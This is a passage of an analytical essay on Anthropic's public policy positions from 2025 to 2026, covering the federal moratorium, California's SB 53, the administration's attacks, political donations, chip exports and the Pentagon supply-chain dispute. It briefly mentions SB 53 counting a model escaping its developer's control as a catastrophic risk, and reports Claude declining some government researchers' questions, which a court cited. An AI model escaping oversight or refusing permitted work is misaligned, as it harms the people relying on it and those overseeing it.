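However, nobody has reported that Amazon or Google asked Amodei to keep quiet. They may have wanted the moratorium but not thought his opposition worth a quarrel. Suppose the moratorium was worth $1 billion to Amazon, and the article made it one percentage point less likely to pass, for an expected loss of $10 million. If Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $20 billion, a dispute that lowered its value by just 0.1% would have cost Amazon twice as much. Amazon would also have borne that loss alone,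 while every other company that wanted the moratorium would have benefited from Anthropic's silence. These figures are invented, but they show how an investor can lobby hard for a law and still leave a company it partly owns free to oppose it.

Commercial interest doesn't explain Anthropic's stance very well. The moratorium would have freed Anthropic from the same state laws as its competitors, and a company of its size probably finds fifty sets of rules harder to follow than Google does. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill from customers and staff who care about safety, but the simplest explanation is that Amodei believed what he wrote. He had told Newsom in 2024 that he doubted Congress would act in time, and the moratorium would have left regulation to Congress.

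### What SB 53 requires

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate the largest models. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, gives the fullest account of the rewritten bill and calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

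The bill covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must assess "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

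A large developer has to:

- publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for these risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- give employees who work on these risks a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company

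Smaller developers that train equally large models have to publish only basic facts about them. But every covered developer must report critical safety incidents, and none may retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine the developer for failing to publish a framework or for breaking it, but does not judge whether the framework is any good. A company could therefore lawfully lower its standards if it did so publicly.

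The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. If spies copied a model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition requires death or bodily injury.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
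| Duty to withhold an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors' staff | Employees responsible for the relevant risks |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
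| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |

For a model trained with $200 million of computing, SB 1047's first fine could have been 20 times SB 53's maximum. But SB 1047's fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat of it, while SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer just for failing to publish a required document.

SB 53 had been stricter until a few days before Anthropic endorsed it. The amendments of 5 September removed or confirmed the removal of several burdens. The committee's list of changes since it had last voted on the bill includes the following:

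- no independent audits, which an earlier version required from 2030
- a maximum fine of $1 million instead of $10 million
- a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million
- no whistleblower protection for contractors
- no power for the attorney general to change which developers the bill covers

### The endorsement and the objections

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* called it the first large AI company to do so. The company plainly encouraged California to pass the bill, with none of the hesitation of Amodei's letter about SB 1047.

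Anthropic still thought it best for the federal government to handle AI safety, but argued that technical progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It supported SB 53 mainly because of competition between developers. As models become more powerful, a developer that spends time on safety work and disclosure could fall behind rivals that don't, so each has an incentive to do less. A legal requirement on all developers removes that incentive, at least for disclosure. Anthropic also said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

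Anthropic wanted parts of SB 53 to be stronger. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and thought developers should have to describe their tests in more detail. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, shortly after legislators had taken that power away from the attorney general and left a state department to make recommendations. These requests are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic simply wanted the weakest bill available. But it had already given its support, so legislators did not need to grant them. In the letter to the legislature that the committee reproduces, Anthropic requested no changes and conceded only that no major bill is perfect.

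SB 53 also gave Anthropic three things it had failed to get in 2024: 15 days to report an incident, no protection for contractors' staff and no customer checks. In other respects the bill went further than the framework Anthropic had proposed in July. That framework required no incident reports and no reports to the state on internal use, and it protected whistleblowers only by making false statements illegal.

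The largest change since 2024 was in liability. SB 53 has the light enforcement before harm that Anthropic wanted in 2024, but lacks the liability after a catastrophe that was meant to accompany it. Anthropic therefore endorsed a weaker deterrent than the one it had proposed a year earlier. It might have lowered its ambitions to avoid annoying investors, which would be anticipatory restraint, but Newsom's veto is a more obvious reason. A bill with stronger penalties had just failed, and the governor's experts had recommended focusing on transparency.

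The committee's register does not list OpenAI, Meta or Google as supporters or opponents. Most of the opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest version.

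The three groups that wanted amendments made their best argument in a joint letter, which said that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built powerful models while still small. The governor's experts had warned against thresholds like SB 53's revenue threshold for the same reason. Under SB 53, a small developer could train a dangerous model without publishing a safety framework, though it would still have to report incidents. Anthropic had argued that small companies were less likely to build such models and should not carry the burden.

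The groups' complaint about penalties was weaker. They objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", but $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. They also asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, and thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". They had come close to accepting the bill, so Anthropic differed less from the industry in supporting it than in opposing the moratorium.

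### Was the endorsement cheap?

Sceptics can argue that endorsing SB 53 demanded little of Anthropic, since by the company's own account the bill formalised existing practice. McKay, in *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, made the same observation about many of the leading developers. Lansing regards the endorsement as good public relations, since it gave Anthropic something concrete to cite when it says it takes the risks seriously. Anthropic was also ready early, and in December it became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

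The possible fines under SB 53 were trivial for a company that raised $13 billion in the month it endorsed the bill. A board that cared only about profit could have approved the endorsement to help the company's reputation, so the endorsement is little evidence of whether governance protected Anthropic from its investors. There is also no documented sign that Amazon or Google cared what Anthropic did about the bill.

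The suspicion that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals is less convincing. Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so a law that only required those practices would have added little to their burden as well. Anthropic stood to gain later, because its rivals could no longer stop disclosing if that became convenient, though Anthropic could not easily stop either. For a company that expects to go on disclosing anyway, this is a real but modest commercial advantage.

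No other large developer endorsed SB 53, even though it seemed to require little of them, probably because they were thinking about the laws that might follow. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision. That version required incident reports within 72 hours and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company that helps one state pass a mild law will find it harder to argue that other states should stay out, and the next law may be stricter. Anthropic accepted that risk even though it too wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Its endorsement therefore carried a greater burden than SB 53's paperwork, though nobody can say how much greater.

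Anthropic's defenders can also reply that the company invited political retaliation. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two of the White House's technology advisers, had backed the moratorium. Two months after it failed, Anthropic was helping a Democratic state senator pass one of the laws the moratorium would have blocked. The administration could hurt the company in ways unrelated to the cost of complying with SB 53, and officials began to attack it publicly in October. In a prospectus passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic later acknowledged that its advocacy "has in the past drawn" criticism and heightened scrutiny.

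This reply works only if Anthropic saw the danger when it acted, and it probably saw some of it. In his June article, Amodei insisted that the issue was not partisan and praised Trump for restricting chip exports to China and making AI infrastructure easier to build, which suggests that he was trying not to provoke the administration. The risk may have looked smaller by September, because 99 senators had voted to remove the moratorium and California's Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37–0. The article is better evidence of independence than the endorsement, because Amodei published it when the moratorium still had a good chance of becoming law, and he contradicted both the White House and his company's largest investors.

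It is harder to credit the trust with either decision. The trust's two directors could have backed Amodei against an investor, but no report suggests they needed to. Anthropic also didn't need to be a benefit corporation to take these positions, because an ordinary company's chief executive can write a newspaper article, and its board can support a law that costs almost nothing to obey.

The trust's connection with SB 53 came through Cuéllar, a former judge who had been one of the three leaders of the expert group whose report Wiener used. The trustees who elected him presumably had no objection to his approach to AI regulation, but he joined them in January 2026, four months after Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

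## October 2025 to spring 2026: attacks from the administration and money for campaigns

The White House's AI adviser attacked Anthropic soon after SB 53, which the company had endorsed, became law. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), he argued that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity, and that they must admit the danger before anyone can work out how to live with it. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes him as saying he was "deeply afraid" of where the technology was going.

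David Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called this "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

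The essay prompted the attack, but Anthropic and the administration already disagreed. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium that Sacks supported, and Amodei had criticised the administration's handling of chip exports and once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks denied targeting the company. He noted that the White House had just approved Claude for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as Trump's foe.

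One investor, Reid Hoffman, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Hoffman is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which he said had invested in Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the exchange that followed. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, called Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, agreed with Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

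Hoffman's support is weak evidence of what Anthropic's other backers thought, since he was already at odds with the administration. As far as is known, Sacks and Musk were not speaking as Anthropic shareholders. Amazon and Google, which had far more money in the company, are not known to have taken a side in public. The pressure that October came from the government, and investors mattered mainly because they might worry about what the government would do next.

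### What Amodei defended and what he stressed

Amodei (2025) responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which kept to the positions that had drawn criticism. He defended SB 53, arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress and that the law applied only to the largest developers. He also defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, which he said would have stopped states from acting without offering a federal alternative. To the argument that state laws would help China win, he replied that the greater danger was filling Chinese data centres with American chips.

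Much of the rest was meant to calm the administration. He agreed "strongly" with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI and quoted Vance again at the end. He mentioned a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, Anthropic's offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and his own attendance at an energy summit with Trump. He said that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and had former Trump officials on its advisory council. To answer complaints that Claude leaned left, he cited a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors' models.

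He also played down the disagreement over the moratorium, which in June he had called "far too blunt an instrument". Now he said Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment", as had many other organisations. But it is hard to find a policy he gave up. Anthropic had already stated its preference for a federal standard over a patchwork of state laws, which could look like a concession to Sacks, when it endorsed SB 53 six weeks earlier.

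Fear of losing government revenue is a poor explanation for the change of tone, because the defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4% of the $7 billion annual revenue rate that Amodei reported. He may have worried more about what hostile officials could do to the rest of the company's business.

The statement also contains a rare direct claim that Anthropic's legal form affects its policy stances. Amodei wrote that the company engages in public debate as it does "because we are a public benefit corporation with a mission", and because it wants to maintain America's lead in AI. This shows how he explains the company's conduct, but it would be better evidence of insulation if he had named a decision that an ordinary corporation's board would have refused to make.

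### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Sacks seems to have meant that a large company frightens legislators into passing rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If he was right, commercial interest explains Anthropic's policy stances, so investors would presumably welcome them and the company's governance deserves no credit for them.

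The mechanism is real, because much of the cost of obeying a safety law is the same for a big company as for a small one. If compliance costs $7 million a year in staff and paperwork, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $7 billion in revenue but 10% for a start-up with $70 million, which could easily decide whether the start-up trains its own model. A company that wanted to use the law against smaller competitors would press for rules that apply to everyone, or at least for a low threshold.

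Anthropic did close to the opposite. SB 53 exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. The start-up in the example would pay almost nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay 1.4%. Anthropic's July 2025 framework had suggested a threshold of $100 million, but the company endorsed the bill even though the higher threshold exempted more of its potential competitors.

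Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. This is a good commercial argument. It was also useful to tell venture capital funds, many of which own shares in dozens of start-ups and could lose money if state laws hurt those companies.

The exemption for start-ups doesn't answer every version of the regulatory capture charge. It doesn't protect large companies, which are Anthropic's most dangerous competitors. A company can also benefit by helping to write a rule it finds comfortable, and SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, much as Anthropic had wanted. A legislator who relies on a developer's expertise may adopt its idea of a reasonable burden, even if nobody has bad intentions. The exemption doesn't prevent this kind of influence, which is close to the older sense of capture.

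But a company that wanted light regulation should have preferred the moratorium, which would have protected it from nearly all state AI laws, and should have defended the mild transparency laws once they passed. Instead, Anthropic began asking states for tougher rules. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED in 2026 that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Tougher rules have larger fixed costs, so the suspicion of self-interest would return if Anthropic ever asked legislators to apply them to small developers. In February 2026 it was still saying that transparency rules should cover only companies building the most powerful models.

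Sacks's second claim, that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the many state AI laws, is even weaker. States had been passing laws on discrimination, training data and voice imitation for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophic risk. Trump's later order against state AI laws singled out only Colorado's, which deals with discrimination and which Anthropic is not known to have promoted.

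### Preemption returns

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Meanwhile, the White House was preparing to act without Congress. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published the full text of a draft dated 19 November, which would have created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court.

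One of the draft's legal theories was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Transformer noted that this theory closely resembled one Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The draft also criticised SB 53, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The administration was therefore considering an attack on a law that Anthropic had endorsed.

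Preemption failed first in Congress, where Scalise conceded in early December that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* said it failed for the same reason as in the summer, because Scalise and Ted Cruz had again tried to block state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the defeat a significant loss for Trump and Sacks and reported that the issue was dividing Republicans. Joe Allen, an ally of the broadcaster and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, warned that handing control to technology companies and an ineffective Congress would be "a disaster for the President".

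That same week Amodei was in Washington to mend relations. Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that on 4 December Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties to discuss AI policy, export controls and the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race, a point on which he and Trump agreed.

Trump signed the order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through federal agencies. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky et al., 2025) lists the Justice and Commerce departments, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies directed to act. The Commerce Department was to identify objectionable state laws and set conditions for states to receive certain federal money, while the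 Justice Department was to sue. Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* notes that the order spares some areas, including child protection and state governments' own use of AI. The final text omitted the earlier criticism of SB 53, but the government could still challenge the law later.

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the order. Eight days after Trump signed it, Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53, praised the law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments, and asked for a federal transparency standard. It said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration, and did not mention the order.

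This is the most likely case of real softening in the period. In June, Amodei had written a newspaper article against a bill that the White House's technology advisers supported. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and Anthropic talked about something else. An innocent explanation is that an article might sway senators on a bill but would not reverse a signed order. That explanation is weaker for the three weeks when the draft order was public but unsigned.

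The White House sent Congress its own proposal on 20 March 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) reports that the four-page document made 27 recommendations and that Sacks prepared it with Michael Kratsios days before Sacks's term as a special adviser expired. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) welcomed the proposal as a sign of an emerging consensus against preemption without a national framework, which was roughly the position Amodei had argued for nine months earlier.

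The agreement was mostly about form, though. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists the framework's seven objectives, which include child protection, free speech, copyright and workforce training. None is specifically about preventing catastrophes from the most powerful models. The White House also wanted Congress to override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had wanted developers to be liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a disaster. According to Steptoe, a rival proposal in Congress would impose much more detailed requirements on developers than the framework would. Anthropic does not seem to have taken a public position on either document when it appeared.

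Its general position is easier to follow over time:

| Date | Federal proposal | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Opposed it; would accept preemption with a federal transparency standard |
| October 2025 | Second attempt at preemption approaching | Objected to blocking the states without a federal alternative |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Asked for a federal transparency standard; no known comment on the order |
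| February 2026 | White House framework in preparation | Opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" |
| June 2026 | Trump urging Congress to override state rules | Opposed preemption without a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, including independent safety tests |

The last row comes from *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026). Anthropic became more polite to the administration and sometimes kept quiet, but it asked for more in return for accepting preemption. A transparency law would probably have satisfied it in 2025, but a year later it also wanted outside testing.

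Amazon and Google had both lobbied for the moratorium, according to press reports, and may well have wanted these later versions too. No one has reported that either company asked Anthropic to stay silent about the order. The obvious reason for Anthropic's caution is that the administration had spent the autumn attacking it, so an investor who wanted the company to say less would have had little need to ask.

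### Twenty million dollars for Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic started to spend money on the argument. Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a new non-profit organisation led by Republican and Democratic strategists. It wrote that AI policy decisions in the next few years would affect nearly every part of public life, and that "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side. The group's priorities were:

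- transparency rules for the companies that build the most powerful models
- a strong federal framework, and no preemption without one
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

Leading the Future was on the other side. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $125 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and others in the industry. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million that year,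 more than six times Anthropic's gift, to elect allies who favoured lighter regulation.

It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic's donations to Public First Action paid for election campaigns. The group had ties to two super PACs, one for each party. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first donation as money to back candidates and named Marsha Blackburn, by then running for governor of Tennessee, as one the group supported. But when Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said both donations were solely for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026).

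Both accounts may be accurate. The restriction keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's employees could contribute more directly from April, when the company set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee that gives to both parties and can accept up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

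The opposing donors had no known shares in Anthropic, so they could not pressure it as owners. Brockman is an executive at a competitor, and Andreessen Horowitz held a stake in that competitor. Their donations show how much parts of Silicon Valley disliked Anthropic's politics.

Anthropic's actual investors had a good opportunity to object to the gift, because the company raised $30 billion in the same month. The gift equaled about 7 cents for every $100 raised, and investors could have worried more about further retaliation from the administration than about the money itself. Some may have complained in private, but after four months of public attacks, investors as a group valued the company at $380 billion, more than twice its $183 billion valuation in September 2025.

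The gift is more consistent with investor indifference and plentiful capital than with the influence of governance. A board does not need a trust's protection to make a gift that its investors barely notice, and ordinary corporations often give money to political groups. Still, despite its conciliatory tone in October and December, Anthropic was not trying only to placate the White House, since the group it funded opposed the president on both preemption and chip exports.

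### Nvidia and chips for China

Chip exports are a harder test because an investor, Nvidia, stood to lose a lot of business. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and it wanted to sell more of them to China. Amodei wanted the US government to block those sales.

Nvidia and Anthropic had clashed before Nvidia invested. In May 2025 Nvidia criticized Anthropic after the company raised concerns about chip smuggling into China, according to The American Bazaar. In November Nvidia nonetheless agreed to invest up to $10 billion, as part of the joint plan with Microsoft, and to work with Anthropic on making their technologies run well together. Nvidia must have known Amodei's views on China by then.

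Anthropic kept speaking publicly afterwards. On 2 December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, submitted testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the most significant factor within America's control that could let China catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* also quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had acted too slowly. Republicans would have liked that criticism better than the conclusion he drew from it.

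Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the sales "a big mistake" with "incredible national security implications". "I think this is crazy," he said in the interview covered in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "It’s a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives the end of the sentence, in which he imagined the seller bragging that Boeing, presumably standing for Nvidia, had made the casings.

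Storyboard18 (2026) noted that this was odd, because Anthropic and Nvidia had announced their partnership only two months before and Nvidia's processors power Claude on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Amodei then lobbied Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that he met Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, on 10 February. The same day, she announced that she would introduce a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China. The two senators had probably agreed on the plan before the meeting, but Anthropic was now helping to build support for a law that would restrict one of its own investors' sales. On 12 February it gave $20 million to a group that also wanted export controls.

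Nvidia's public response was mild enough that the partnership survived. How much of the original $10 billion it had paid by then is not publicly known. But in November, ten months after Davos, it bought $10 billion of shares in the private placement that accompanied Anthropic's listing, which suggests it was not trying to punish the company.

Nvidia may have had less power over Anthropic than it seemed. The $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February included only part of what Nvidia and Microsoft had promised, so at least half came from other investors. Withholding chips would also have been difficult, because Anthropic rents most of its computing from cloud companies, and Nvidia would have had to cut supplies to Microsoft or Amazon to hurt one of their customers. Anthropic also runs Claude on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and would have used more of them after a quarrel with Nvidia.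 Losing a large customer to rival chips could easily have been worse for Nvidia than tolerating an insult.

Commercial interest may partly explain Amodei's stance as well. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, and every chip that goes to China is one that an American cloud company can't buy. Amazon and Google may quietly have agreed with him for the same reasons, in which case Nvidia was isolated among the large investors. But Anthropic could have let others make the argument, or made it in private, and still had these advantages. Publicly comparing the sales to arming North Korea didn't get the company any more chips. The principle had also cost Anthropic money, since it had already stopped selling its own services to Chinese-controlled companies, at what Amodei described as a significant short-term loss of revenue.

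So Nvidia wanted a different policy and had some means of pressing for it, but Anthropic kept its position and argued for it more loudly. No other stance in the record up to that point meets the first three conditions so clearly. The fourth is harder to establish. Nvidia had no seat on the board, and the trust could not supply chips. When Amodei spoke at Davos, the trust had elected two or three directors, not yet a majority. Chris Liddell, the director it added early that year, had worked in Trump's first White House and may have been more useful for repairing relations there than for defying a chipmaker. Amodei's conviction and Anthropic's access to other chip suppliers are enough to explain the episode without the trust.

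## February to August 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the dropped pledge to pause

Investors pressed Anthropic more visibly over its dispute with the Pentagon than over any other issue. The Pentagon threatened to cut the company off from defence contractors, which include some of the largest businesses in America. Anthropic kept the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute. In the same week, it dropped its pledge to pause its own development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

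### The two uses Anthropic refused

The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a special government usage policy. In September it insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By early December the talks were going badly, and Albergotti reports a tense meeting between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

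In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly practical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but it did not accept.

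Defence officials considered the exceptions unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. This does not address Amodei's point about purchased records. The Pentagon argued more convincingly that soldiers could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Amodei agreed that the government, not its suppliers, should make military decisions.

The dispute was about what Anthropic would sell, not about legislation such as SB 53 or the moratorium. The surveillance exception was still related to legislation, because Amodei wanted a contract to forbid surveillance that he thought the law wrongly allowed.

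### From the deadline to the designation

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of defence work. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential.

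He refused on 26 February. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest offer looked like a compromise but contained legal wording that would let the military ignore the safeguards "at will".

The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, according to Firstpost's *'Unprecedented': Anthropic responds to Hegseth's directive calling company a 'supply chain risk'*. Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Taken literally, this could have stopped Amazon from renting computing capacity to Anthropic, since Amazon also sells cloud services to the Pentagon.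 OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) says it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Even so, the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

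The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $19 billion in early March. Business customers provided far more, about 80% of revenue, or roughly $15 billion a year. If the dispute had driven away customers responsible for a tenth of that, Anthropic would have lost $1.5 billion a year, 15 times as much as the contract could bring in.

### Where the lawsuits stand

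Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*. It won one in August and lost the other in September, so accounts written a few weeks apart seem to contradict each other.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal supply-chain security |
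| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| Position on 20 November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

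The statute in the California case defines the risk as sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington majority could therefore uphold the second designation without finding that Anthropic intended harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

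According to Steptoe, the majority was persuaded partly because Claude had declined to help some government researchers with their questions and Anthropic had said that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. Anthropic's statement seems to conflict with what Amodei wrote in February, that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The two might be compatible if Anthropic was only explaining its terms, but the court thought the Pentagon had reason to worry.

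The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic, in violation of the company's freedom of speech. If she was right, the government punished Anthropic partly for speaking about AI policy. The appeals court majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. On that view, the company suffered for a restriction on its product.

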